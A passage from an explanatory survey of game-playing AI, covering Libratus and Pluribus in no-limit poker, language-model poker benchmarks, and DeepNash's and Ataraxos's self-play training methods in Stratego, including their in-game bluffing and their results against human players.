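In the first two rounds, Libratus mostly played from the blueprint and still rounded its opponents' bets to sizes in it. A player who found a size that Libratus rounded badly could keep betting that amount. Each day of the match against professionals, Libratus therefore recorded which first-round bet sizes its opponents used most as a group. It picked three, favouring sizes that were common and far from any in the blueprint, and computed responses overnight. If a calculation had converged by morning, Libratus added the new branch to the blueprint.

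These calculations looked for equilibrium responses rather than weaknesses in the opponents, and Brown and Sandholm say the repairs work against anyone. Normally the calculation also included a standard bet size, so that it did not assume the opponent would always choose the new one. A riskier version left out the standard size, and Libratus used its results only against an opponent who chose the new size most of the time.

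### The match in January 2017

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. The players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the organizers divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did against Libratus than the worst performer, which gave all four a financial reason to play well throughout.

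Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (The Gradient, *Libratus*). It won about 17,600 big blinds over the match and finished ahead of each player. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. If the hands were independent, a result this good would arise by luck about twice in 10,000 matches between equals. Both sides adapted during the match, so the hands were not quite independent, but the margin is so large that this hardly matters.

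DeepStack, which Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues presented in 2017, played the same game and used a similar method of re-solving, developed independently. In the first two betting rounds, it looked only part of the way through the hand and used a neural network to estimate the value of the positions it reached. It could therefore compute a response to an opponent's exact bet from the start, whereas Libratus usually rounded early bets. Libratus passed the harder test, however. DeepStack beat professionals in an internet experiment, but they did not specialize in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, add that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs head to head, as Libratus had done.

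### Six players and no guarantee

Most people play hold'em at tables of more than two players, where an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. In their paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring, trying to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing everyone evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If each player separately computes one of them and takes a place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to build a program that consistently beats elite players in practice, rather than to find an equilibrium.

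Pluribus also starts with a blueprint from self-play, but it needed far less computation than Libratus. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours. Renting that much computing would have cost about $144 at 2019 prices. A weighting scheme made the nearly random choices from early rounds of self-play fade from the regrets sooner. In 95 per cent of self-play rounds, the program skipped most actions with extremely poor regrets, which is especially useful with six players because good play involves folding most hands early. After the first betting round, the blueprint sorts all combinations of cards into only 200 groups per betting round.

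A blueprint this coarse would not beat professionals, so Pluribus normally follows it only in the first betting round. From the second round on, it always searches for a better strategy during play. Libratus could solve a subgame to the end of the hand, but each additional player makes the subgame much larger, so Pluribus stops its search earlier. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that stopping early cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000, and they consider it the most important improvement in Pluribus.

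### Searching part of the way

A search that stops early needs a value for each position where it stops, and under imperfect information no single number will do. DeepStack estimated values for different beliefs about the hidden cards, which meant solving huge numbers of subgames in advance. Pluribus uses a cheaper method. Wherever the search stops, each remaining player chooses among four strategies for the rest of the hand:

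1. the blueprint;
2. the blueprint with every probability of folding multiplied by five;
3. the blueprint with every probability of calling multiplied by five;
4. the blueprint with every probability of raising multiplied by five.

After the multiplication, the program scales the probabilities so they add up to one again. If the blueprint folds 20 per cent of the time, calls 50 per cent and raises 30 per cent, the version biased towards folding folds 56 per cent of the time, calls 28 per cent and raises 17 per cent.

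The search treats this choice as one more move in the game. Players can mix the four strategies, but they must make the same choice in all positions they cannot tell apart, so nobody can use knowledge of the other players' cards. A plan that bluffed too often would lose value because opponents in the search could switch to the strategy that calls more, and if it bluffed too seldom, they could switch to the one that folds more. Pluribus therefore has to find a balanced plan without knowing which of these opponents it faces. An earlier two-player version of the search let only the opponent choose, which made the searching player too defensive.

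Pluribus also estimates what cards each player holds. At the start of a hand, it gives each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards the same probability. After each betting round, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, assuming that opponents act as Pluribus would in their place. If it would raise three times as often with a pair of aces as with a pair of fives, an opponent's raise triples the probability of aces relative to fives. It also tracks the probabilities an observer would assign to its own cards, so that it can balance its play across every pair it could hold.

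The assumption about opponents makes this a form of unsafe solving. Brown and Sandholm accept the risk because careful unsafe methods tend to win more in practice and are about four times faster here. To limit the risk, Pluribus always solves from the start of the current betting round rather than from its latest decision, so the calculation allows for opponents who departed from the expected strategy earlier in the round.

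### Winning by more than luck

The cards affect poker results so much that even 10,000 hands is a small sample. The Pluribus team reduced the effect of luck with a method called AIVAT. Suppose the next shared card is equally likely to be good or bad for Pluribus, and the program estimates that its position will be worth 3 big blinds after a good card and −1 after a bad one. The average is 1, so AIVAT subtracts 2 from the result of the hand if the good card comes and adds 2 if the bad card comes. These corrections average out to zero, so poor estimates do not favour either side, but they remove less of the luck than good ones.

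AIVAT makes the same correction for Pluribus's own random choices. It also uses Pluribus's strategy for every hand the program might have held to estimate what the program would have won with each. It cannot correct for the human players' choices, because nobody knows the probabilities of those choices. AIVAT reduced the variance about ninefold, which cut the standard error to about a third.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways. In one test, five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker, played with one copy of the program for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They shared $50,000, earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on their results. The players used fixed aliases, so they could study each other's habits, and the organizers did not hide which player was Pluribus. In the other test, one professional faced five copies of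 the program. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands for $2,000, with another $2,000 for whichever of them did better. The copies did not know who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately work together.

| Test | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb per hand) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
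| One professional, five copies | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias only | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson only | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

These results are good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, but much weaker evidence than the 2017 match gave for Libratus. In the test against five professionals, a conventional 95 per cent interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb per hand. The result is significant only because Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checked whether Pluribus was winning but not whether it was losing. The players completed 13 more hands than planned, and including these would have raised the margin from 47.7 to 50.9. Without AIVAT, the standard error would have been around 75, and the test would have shown very little. Pluribus also won in the second test, which makes luck a less likely explanation for both results, but neither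 test ranks Pluribus against each professional individually.

### Large bets and unusual habits

Libratus often made "overbets", bets larger than the pot. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), these were not part of top-level play at the time. The three-card game shows why they can be profitable. With a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, the bettor earned 0.75 a hand. If the bet is 2, the caller should call only a third of the time, so an ace earns 1 + 2/3 = 1.67 on average. Bluffs still break even, and the bettor's overall average rises to 0.83. The bettor must also bluff more often, with two thirds of the queens rather than half, so that bluffs make up two fifths of the bets and the caller remains indifferent between calling and folding. In real poker, a bettor is seldom sure of having either the best or the worst hand, so overbets suit only some situations.

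Pluribus also bluffed for large amounts. Carnegie Mellon University published a recording of what it called a "massive bluff" that succeeded against professionals. The two *Science* articles do not give bluffing rates for either program in these matches, and one recorded hand cannot show how often Pluribus made such bluffs. Pluribus played a fixed strategy that did not adjust to its opponents' tendencies, such as folding too often. It bluffed when that strategy assigned some probability to betting a weak hand and the random draw selected that bet.

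Pluribus's play matched professional opinion on "limping", which means entering a hand by just matching the big blind instead of raising. Players consider this a mistake except for the player who has already put in half that amount as a compulsory bet. Pluribus limped early in its training but gradually stopped, except in that seat. However, it made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. In a donk bet, a player who ended the previous round by calling opens the next one with a bet, when the convention is to let the player who was betting continue. Since Pluribus learned from no human games, its play is independent support for the convention on limping, and its success despite the donk bets suggests that the advice against them was too strict.

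### The human part

The overnight repairs are the clearest case of human play shaping one of these programs. Libratus filled in up to three missing branches a day, fewer than 60 in the whole match. The professionals' bets determined which branches it filled in, but not how. A program without opponents to learn from would have had to guess which of a vast number of missing branches to fill in.

Pluribus made no such repairs. Its designers chose its raise sizes by hand, but based them on the sizes earlier versions had used often. They also grouped hands in the blueprint using features specific to poker, and decided that opponents in the search should lean towards folding, calling or raising. These decisions required knowledge of poker, and they determined which options the program considered and how finely it distinguished its cards. Pluribus learned how often to bluff through self-play.

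Recent work tries to remove some of these decisions. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) describes a self-play program that learns bet sizes from a continuous range, so nobody has to list them in advance. After four days of training, it played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, and won by 13.5 mbb per hand. The margin of error was 36.7, so the two were about level. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) uses a language model to group hands. The model proposes strategically important features based on the rules. On two late-stage poker situations, its groupings reduced exploitability by up to 62 per cent compared with sorting hands by their chance of winning. They also beat a simple ranking in a newly invented game that could not have been in the model's training data. This method reduces the work for poker experts, but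 it reintroduces human data because the language model was trained on human writing.

### Poker programs in 2025 and 2026

Brown called six-player poker the "final milestone" in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019) and said his team would move on from the game. He and Sandholm did not release the code of Libratus or Pluribus, because people play poker for money and the risk seemed too great. Researchers have since relied on other opponents. Slumbot has been open to anyone since 2021, but it plays from a precomputed strategy with a limited set of bets. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, now offers a stronger opponent. (GTO stands for "game-theory optimal", the players' term for equilibrium play.) Its program learned through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and computes its strategies during play. According to Provost and colleagues, who work for the company,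 it beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands in 2022.

Most of the recent interest is in whether general-purpose language models can play. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against the company's program, with no tools and no special training, and used AIVAT to reduce luck. Some of the results, converted to mbb per hand:

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard's program |
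|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 |
| Folding whenever possible | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, which came out less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4, so these figures may soon be out of date. The company is testing other systems against its own product and benefits from a large gap, but it lets outside researchers run the same test.

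Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own cards wrong in about 2 per cent of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. The models also seem to look for the best action for the hand they hold, without accounting for how they would play the other hands they might have. When facing an opening raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best cards, so an observant opponent would know it held them. The honest bettor in the three-card game makes the same mistake. The models' training data includes plenty about bluffing, and *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that they can often discuss it well while failing to bluff and call at the right frequencies.

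The benchmark probably understates this weakness. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit players who bluff too rarely. In the three-card game, too, a bettor who never bluffed won as much against the equilibrium caller as one who bluffed correctly. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures only actions that lose money against an equilibrium player, and they expect the models to be highly exploitable.

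Matches between models could reveal more if the models adapt to each other. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a tournament between models in two-player no-limit hold'em. According to *Game Arena* (2026), the instructions, written with advice from professionals, tell each model to play the equilibrium by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. The organizers reduce luck by mirroring hands, so that each side also plays the cards the other side had.

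Human advice improves the models' results considerably. Li and colleagues gave them a library of guidance written by experienced players, covering about 60 betting situations, 23 classes of hand and 46 levels of betting pressure. A separate program reads the cards, looks up the relevant advice and limits the model to reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard's program fell from 132 mbb per hand to 57, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 to 80. Both lost less than Slumbot had against the same opponent, although this does not show that either would beat Slumbot. Li and colleagues call the method free of training and solvers because it uses neither during play, but the experts who wrote the advice had studied equilibrium strategies for years, and the library includes tables of how often to play each starting hand.

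In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with imitation and reinforcement learning. Its explanations improved, but its play still fell short of game-theoretic standards. They got better results by letting the model call a solver to choose the action and then explain the choice.

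## Learning Stratego by self-play without search: DeepNash

Pluribus could track every hand an opponent might hold, because hold'em has only 1,326. In Stratego, the opponent's pieces can start in more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash, presented in 2022, reached expert level in Stratego through self-play, without CFR and with almost no looking ahead during play.

### Forty hidden pieces

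Two players, red and blue, share a board of 10 by 10 squares, eight of which are lakes that no piece can enter. Before play begins, each player secretly places 40 pieces on the four nearest rows:

| Piece | Rank | Number | Special rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 10 | 1 | Loses if a Spy attacks it |
| General | 9 | 1 | |
| Colonel | 8 | 2 | |
| Major | 7 | 3 | |
| Captain | 6 | 4 | |
| Lieutenant | 5 | 4 | |
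| Sergeant | 4 | 4 | |
| Miner | 3 | 5 | Captures Bombs |
| Scout | 2 | 8 | Moves any distance in a straight line |
| Spy | lowest | 1 | Captures the Marshal when it attacks first |
| Bomb | none | 6 | Cannot move; beats every attacker except a Miner |
| Flag | none | 1 | Cannot move; a player who loses it loses the game |

Players take turns moving one piece, normally by one square and never diagonally. A player attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. The players then reveal both pieces, and the lower-ranking one leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both leave. A player wins by capturing the Flag or by leaving the opponent with nothing to move.

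Each player can see where the opponent's pieces stand, but not what they are. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that has moved several squares at once must be a Scout. Until a battle reveals a piece, the only other clues to its rank come from how the opponent uses it, which makes bluffing possible.

A player's 40 pieces can be arranged in 40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4!³ × 3! × 2!) ways, or about 1.4 × 10³³. Perolat and colleagues give a figure of 10⁶⁶ starting positions, which counts both players' arrangements together. They put the size of the game tree at 10⁵³⁵, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit hold'em.

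### Why the poker methods do not fit

Cepheus needed 11 terabytes for about 10¹³ information sets, and Stratego has far too many to store in a table. Neural versions of CFR use less memory, but they still need the average of all the strategies the program has tried. A developer must either store every past network or train another network to imitate the average, which adds errors.

Versions of CFR that learn from single sampled games have a further problem in long games. To correct for the sampling, they divide each result by the probability of the program making the moves that led to it. If a program chose each of 50 moves with probability one half, this would multiply the result by about 10¹⁵. A few such games would outweigh everything else the network had learned. Stratego games often last hundreds of moves, whereas a hand of poker ends after a handful of decisions.

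The search methods in Libratus and Pluribus fail in Stratego for a different reason. Both programs computed a plan for every hand they or their opponents might hold, which is infeasible for Stratego's 10³³ arrangements. Stratego also lacks poker's betting rounds, which give a search natural places to start and stop. DeepMind therefore used a *model-free* method instead of search. The program learns directly from the results of its games and never estimates which hidden arrangements are likely. Ataraxos later showed that another kind of search can work in Stratego.

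### Self-play that goes round in circles

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match, and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads half the time.

Suppose both players learn by a simple rule called *replicator dynamics*, which makes an action more likely when it does better than the player's current average, and less likely when it does worse. If p is the probability that the first player chooses heads and q the probability that the second does, the rule changes them at the rates

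dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 4p).

Under these equations, the product p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) never changes. At the equilibrium it equals 1/16, its highest possible value. Players who start anywhere else have a lower value, so they can never arrive. If the first player starts with 90 per cent heads and the second with 50 per cent, they pass through these points:

| First player's heads | Second player's heads |
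|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 |

When the first player plays heads, the second profits by switching to tails. The first then switches to tails, the second goes back to heads, and the cycle repeats. Only their average play over a whole cycle is at the equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a large family of learning rules in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. They proved that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, again and again. The players' average regret still falls towards zero, so low regret does not mean that the players have settled. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the result to games with sequential moves and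 hidden information. The rules in this family already include a penalty that smooths the player's choices, but it is weighed against the total of all past payoffs, so it matters less as that total grows.

Naive self-play can diverge or become chaotic as well as cycle, and may end with a strategy that is as exploitable as possible, according to Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. In Stratego, one version of a program might bluff too often, the next might attack every suspicious piece, and a third might stop bluffing, with no lasting progress.

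### Regularized Nash Dynamics

DeepNash's algorithm, *Regularized Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), keeps a learning rule of this kind but changes the game that the players are learning. *Regularization* here means a penalty that keeps a strategy near a reference strategy. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that a player pays for moving away from the reference.
2. Let both players learn in this changed game until they settle at a fixed point.
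3. Make that fixed point the new reference, and start again.

Let r be a player's original reward, π(a) the probability with which the player chooses action a, and ρ(a) its probability under the reference. For the opponent's action b, the corresponding probabilities are π′(b) and ρ′(b). The changed reward is

r − η log[π(a) / ρ(a)] + η log[π′(b) / ρ′(b)],

where η sets the strength of the penalty. A player who chooses an action more often than the reference does pays for it each time, and the opponent receives the payment. The game therefore remains zero-sum. The reference must give every action some probability, since the penalty would otherwise be infinite.

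The changed game has a single fixed point, and the players approach it instead of circling. Their distance from it, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least η. But the penalty shifts this point away from the equilibrium of the original game, so the third step is necessary. Each new reference moves the fixed point closer to the true equilibrium, and the 2020 paper proves that the sequence of fixed points converges to it.

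Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on matching pennies with η = 0.2 and a starting reference in which both players choose heads with probability 0.999. At the first fixed point, the first player chooses heads with probability 0.896 and the second with probability 0.263. Against this opponent, the first player loses 0.47 on average with heads and wins 0.47 with tails. But the reference almost never chooses tails, so choosing it with probability 0.104 incurs a penalty of 0.2 × log(0.104 / 0.001), or 0.93. Heads earns a bonus of 0.02 because the player chooses it slightly less often than the reference does. Both actions are therefore worth about −0.45, before adding the opponent's penalty, which is the same for both. The first player has no reason to change, although tails would win on average in the ordinary game.

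Solving the same equations for the following rounds gives:

| | First player's heads | Second player's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| First fixed point | 0.896 | 0.263 |
| Second fixed point | 0.472 | 0.386 |
| Third fixed point | 0.477 | 0.501 |
| Fourth fixed point | 0.499 | 0.505 |

A larger η makes each round settle faster and more reliably, but it also keeps the round's fixed point closer to the old reference, so the algorithm may need more rounds. Unlike CFR, R-NaD approaches equilibrium with its current strategy, so the program does not need to average its past networks.

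*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) still uses R-NaD, in a program that learns a model of a game and then trains on imagined play. Holeček and Lisý chose it partly for its convergence guarantee and partly because it reportedly needs less tuning than the alternatives.

R-NaD may not be the best choice, however. Rudolph and colleagues compared learning methods in 7,000 training runs on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. R-NaD did not outperform general-purpose learning methods that also penalize extreme strategies and limit the size of each update. Four of the researchers also built Ataraxos, and one of the methods that did well was their own, but they measured exploitability exactly and included every run in the paper. The games have millions of information sets but are still tiny compared with Stratego. The results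 suggest that regularization and small updates matter more than R-NaD's particular formula.

### The neural version

DeepNash replaces the table of probabilities with a neural network. Its input is a stack of 82 grids, each the size of the board, that show its own pieces, the last 40 moves, and what each player could know about the other's pieces from the rules alone. For example, an enemy piece that has moved one square at the start of the game is a Scout with probability 8/33, because 8 of the 33 movable pieces are Scouts. The input also includes the probabilities that the opponent could calculate in the same way for DeepNash's pieces. These show which pieces could still pass for a Marshal, which is useful for bluffing.

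The network places the 40 pieces one at a time, beginning with the Flag. On each turn, it first chooses which piece to move and then where to move it. Another output estimates the value of the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. DeepNash learns placement and movement together, so each adapts to the other.

In each learning step, the program uses 768 complete games played against itself, with the penalty applied at every move. It works backwards from the end of each game to estimate how good each chosen action was, and uses these estimates to adjust the network. The penalty strength is again 0.2. The program replaces the reference every 10,000 steps early in training and every 100,000 steps later on, gradually blending the old reward into the new one. The network never settles exactly, so each new reference is only an approximate fixed point, and the proof for small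 games does not strictly cover DeepNash.

DeepNash trained for 7.21 million steps, or about 5.5 billion games, on 1,024 nodes of Google's machine-learning chips. One of its creators recalled that training lasted two to three months. On that basis, Sokota and colleagues estimate that it cost $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices.

### Filtering out blunders

The network gives every legal move at least a small probability, including moves that lose the game. A player with a 0.1 per cent chance of blundering on each turn has a 39 per cent chance of blundering at least once in 500 turns. An opponent can wait for a blunder by moving pieces back and forth.

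DeepMind fine-tuned the network late in training using a rule that removes every action with a probability below 3 per cent and rounds the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32. In real games, a similar filter rounds move probabilities to multiples of 1/16. Because the filter uses only probabilities, it removes rare bluffs along with rare blunders, unless no other action is left. Perolat and colleagues kept the filter mild because a player who is too predictable is easy to exploit.

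Other filters apply only during play. One limits how often DeepNash can threaten the same piece by shuffling back and forth, which annoyed human opponents and sometimes led to a draw in a game it could have won. DeepMind scored a game as a draw after 200 moves without an attack. To discourage waiting, the program overstates this count in its input, showing three quarters of the limit when the game is halfway there. Another filter applies the assumptions about sensible play described earlier, such as that a Spy would attack a known Marshal.

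The last filter looks two steps ahead. For each move, it assumes that the opponent's hidden pieces are whatever would suit DeepNash best, and that the opponent then makes the most damaging safe reply. It removes the move if the resulting position is still clearly worse than the current one. This is DeepNash's only lookahead. It does not rank the remaining moves, and it affected fewer than 1.5 per cent of turns in the games against people. Neither this filter nor the assumptions about sensible play made DeepNash significantly better against a copy without them, but both seemed to prevent mistakes that human opponents had exposed.

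### Results against people and programs

DeepNash won 42 of the 50 ranked games it played in April 2022 on Gravon, then the largest website for online Stratego. If the games were independent, a 95 per cent interval for its true win rate would run from about 71 to 92 per cent. Its rating of 1799 put it third on the site's list for 2022, behind players at 1868 and 1831, and third on the all-time list, which goes back to 2002.

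In a discussion of *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game* (2022), the Stratego player sanxiyn argued that novices cannot beat experts, but experts could sometimes beat even a perfect player, because the game contains some rock-paper-scissors.

DeepNash also played eight other Stratego programs and won at least 97 per cent of its games against each:

| Opponent | Games | Wins | Losses |
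|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Master of the Flag | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Demon of Ignorance | 800 | 97.1% | 1.1% |
| Asmodeus | 800 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Celsius | 800 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Celsius1.1 | 800 | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| PeternLewis | 800 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Vixen | 800 | 100% | 0% |

Probe had won the computer world championship three times. In most of its few wins against DeepNash, Celsius1.1 captured many pieces early with a strong piece, a gamble that usually fails. DeepNash had never trained against any of these programs, so the results show that its strategy works against unfamiliar styles. They are weak evidence of how well it plays against people, because earlier Stratego programs had reached only amateur level.

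None of these results measures exploitability. Measuring it would require finding the best possible reply to DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues consider computationally intractable in Stratego. In poker, programs that did fairly well in matches turned out to be highly exploitable once researchers could calculate their exploitability, and nobody has been able to rule out the same for DeepNash.

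### Expert, but not superhuman

Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon games were a weak test. By 2022, most players had moved to other sites, and the final Gravon ranking for that year lists only 25 people. They judge that DeepNash's opponents were far below the best human players. The opponents also did not know they were part of an official evaluation, so they may not have tried their hardest. They did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy either, so someone who found a weakness had no reason to look for it again in the next game. The professionals who played Libratus, by contrast, spent 20 days searching for weaknesses.

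These critics built a rival program, but DeepNash's record at the 2023 Stratego world championship supports them. It won 19 demonstration games there and lost 9, a win rate of 68 per cent. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer, the champion whom Ataraxos later defeated. DeepNash was therefore an expert player that could beat most strong opponents, but not superhuman. Its creators claimed only human expert level in their paper, although DeepMind's announcement said the game had "now been mastered". Sokota and colleagues offered to arrange a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

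### Three bluffs and a refusal

Perolat and colleagues describe several positions from the Gravon games in which DeepNash, playing blue, misled a human opponent or kept a piece secret.

DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout, one of its weakest pieces, to chase an enemy Colonel whose rank it already knew. Only the General and the Marshal outrank a Colonel. DeepNash had already lost its General, as Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, so the pursuer looked like the Marshal. The opponent led it towards a Spy, the one piece that can capture a Marshal without being lost itself. The Spy attacked the Scout and lost, which removed the greatest danger to DeepNash's real Marshal.

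In another game, DeepNash moved its unrevealed Marshal towards the opponent's Marshal. The opponent sent a known Colonel to capture DeepNash's piece and lost the Colonel, apparently having mistaken the Marshal for a weaker piece, perhaps a Spy trying to get close enough to attack.

DeepNash also brought an unrevealed Scout close to the opponent's Marshal, where it could easily pass for a Spy. A few moves later, one of DeepNash's Majors captured an enemy Lieutenant that could otherwise have captured the Scout and exposed the bluff.

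The first two bluffs depend on each other, as betting an ace and betting a queen did in the three-card game. If only the Marshal advanced boldly, opponents would always run from a bold piece or use a Spy to capture it. If only weak pieces did so, opponents would always attack. Because DeepNash advances both boldly, opponents can't safely rely on either response.

DeepNash also passed up a capture that would have revealed its General. The General could have taken an enemy Captain, but DeepNash's strategy gave some probability to three other moves and none to the capture. Perolat and colleagues suggest that keeping the General hidden was probably worth more than the Captain, although the network doesn't output reasons for its choices.

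Another game shows how much DeepNash valued hidden information. It had lost a Major and a Colonel, while its opponent still had every piece of rank 7 and above. But it had located the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors. None of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been in a battle, and only two had moved. The network evaluated the position at 0.403, equivalent to winning about 70 per cent of the time, and DeepNash won.

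DeepNash also hides information through its starting arrangements, of which it can produce billions. It nearly always puts the Flag on the back row, usually behind Bombs, but occasionally leaves it without that protection. De Boer, the former world champion who advised the team, agrees with occasionally leaving the Flag unprotected because opponents then can't be sure it is behind the Bombs.

These examples prove that self-play alone can produce bluffs that work against experienced people. Perolat and colleagues chose a few positions to illustrate DeepNash's abilities and did not count bluffs across all 50 games, so the examples do not show how often it bluffed or how often its bluffs failed.

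### What people contributed

De Boer, who worked with the team from June 2021, found that DeepNash still occasionally made an obvious mistake that could decide a game, and DeepMind added the two-step lookahead in response. Games against people also prompted the limit on repeated threats and the assumptions about sensible play. All of these additions act on a strategy the network had already learned. They can stop DeepNash making a bad move or correct its record of what an opponent knows, but it learned the chases and disguises by playing against itself.

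## Reaching superhuman Stratego: Ataraxos

Ataraxos reached the superhuman level that DeepNash had not. It played its match against Pim Niemeijer in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Sokota and colleagues first posted their account of it that November, and *Nature* published it on 1 October 2026. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before every move, without planning for every arrangement the opponent might have.

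### Two networks that learn together

Ataraxos uses a *setup network* to place its 40 pieces and a *move network* to play from there. DeepNash used one network for both. Sokota and colleagues separated the tasks because they have little in common and the networks learned best under different settings. The two networks still influence each other, since the setup network supplies the starting positions for the move network's training games, and the results update both. In a smaller training run with random setups, the program's rating rose much less. Random setups are weak, and they also trained the move network on misleading examples of where an opponent's pieces would be.

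In each round of training, 16 graphics processors play about 25,000 games in parallel for 101 moves per player, which yields about five million positions. A move's estimated *advantage* is the difference between what happened after it and what the move network had predicted. The program then learns only from the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Skipping the rest made each round about 2.5 times faster. The network also learned more from the same number of games, an effect that Sokota and colleagues say needs further study.

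Ataraxos's input records which pieces have threatened, fled from, protected or declined to attack which others. DeepNash had hand-written assumptions about sensible play, whereas Ataraxos's input records only events, such as a piece standing next to a known Marshal and not attacking, and the networks learn from self-play what those events suggest. Someone who knew the game had to decide which events were worth recording, but the training used no human games.

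### Large steps first, small steps later

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos trains with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, which keeps it from cycling through the same strategies. DeepNash kept the strength of this penalty fixed and replaced the reference from time to time, whereas Ataraxos keeps the reference fixed and weakens the penalty as training goes on. Its reference, called the *magnet*, picks a movable piece at random and then picks one of that piece's legal moves at random.

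The idea comes from *magnetic mirror descent*, an algorithm that Sokota and others published in 2023. At each update, the new strategy π is the one that maximizes

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − β KL(π, π′),

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, ρ is the magnet and π′ is the current strategy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The α penalty keeps play random. The β penalty limits how far one update can move the strategy, so a larger β means smaller steps. The solution makes π(a) proportional to

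[e^q(a) × ρ(a)^α × π′(a)^β]^(1/(α + β)).

Matching pennies shows why the two penalties have to change together. Suppose both players use this update with a magnet that plays heads half the time. Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies their distance from it (measured in the log-odds of playing heads) by √(1 + β²) / (α + β).

| α | β | Distance from equilibrium after each update |
|---|---|---|
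| 0.2 | 5 | shrinks by 1.9% |
| 0.02 | 5 | grows by 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 50 | shrinks by 0.02% |
| 0 | any | grows |

With a strong penalty, the players can take large steps and still converge. If the penalty becomes ten times weaker and the steps stay the same size, the players spiral outwards. Making the steps ten times smaller lets them converge again, but very slowly. In matching pennies, one could keep the strong penalty because the magnet, random play, is also the equilibrium. Random play is terrible in Stratego, so the penalty has to gradually weaken.

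Ataraxos therefore starts with a strong penalty and large steps, and reduces both over about 42,000 rounds. The move network's α falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network, falls from 0.0001 to 0.000005. Other limits on step size stay in place throughout. For example, the training objective stops rewarding a change once a move's probability has risen or fallen by a fifth in a single round.

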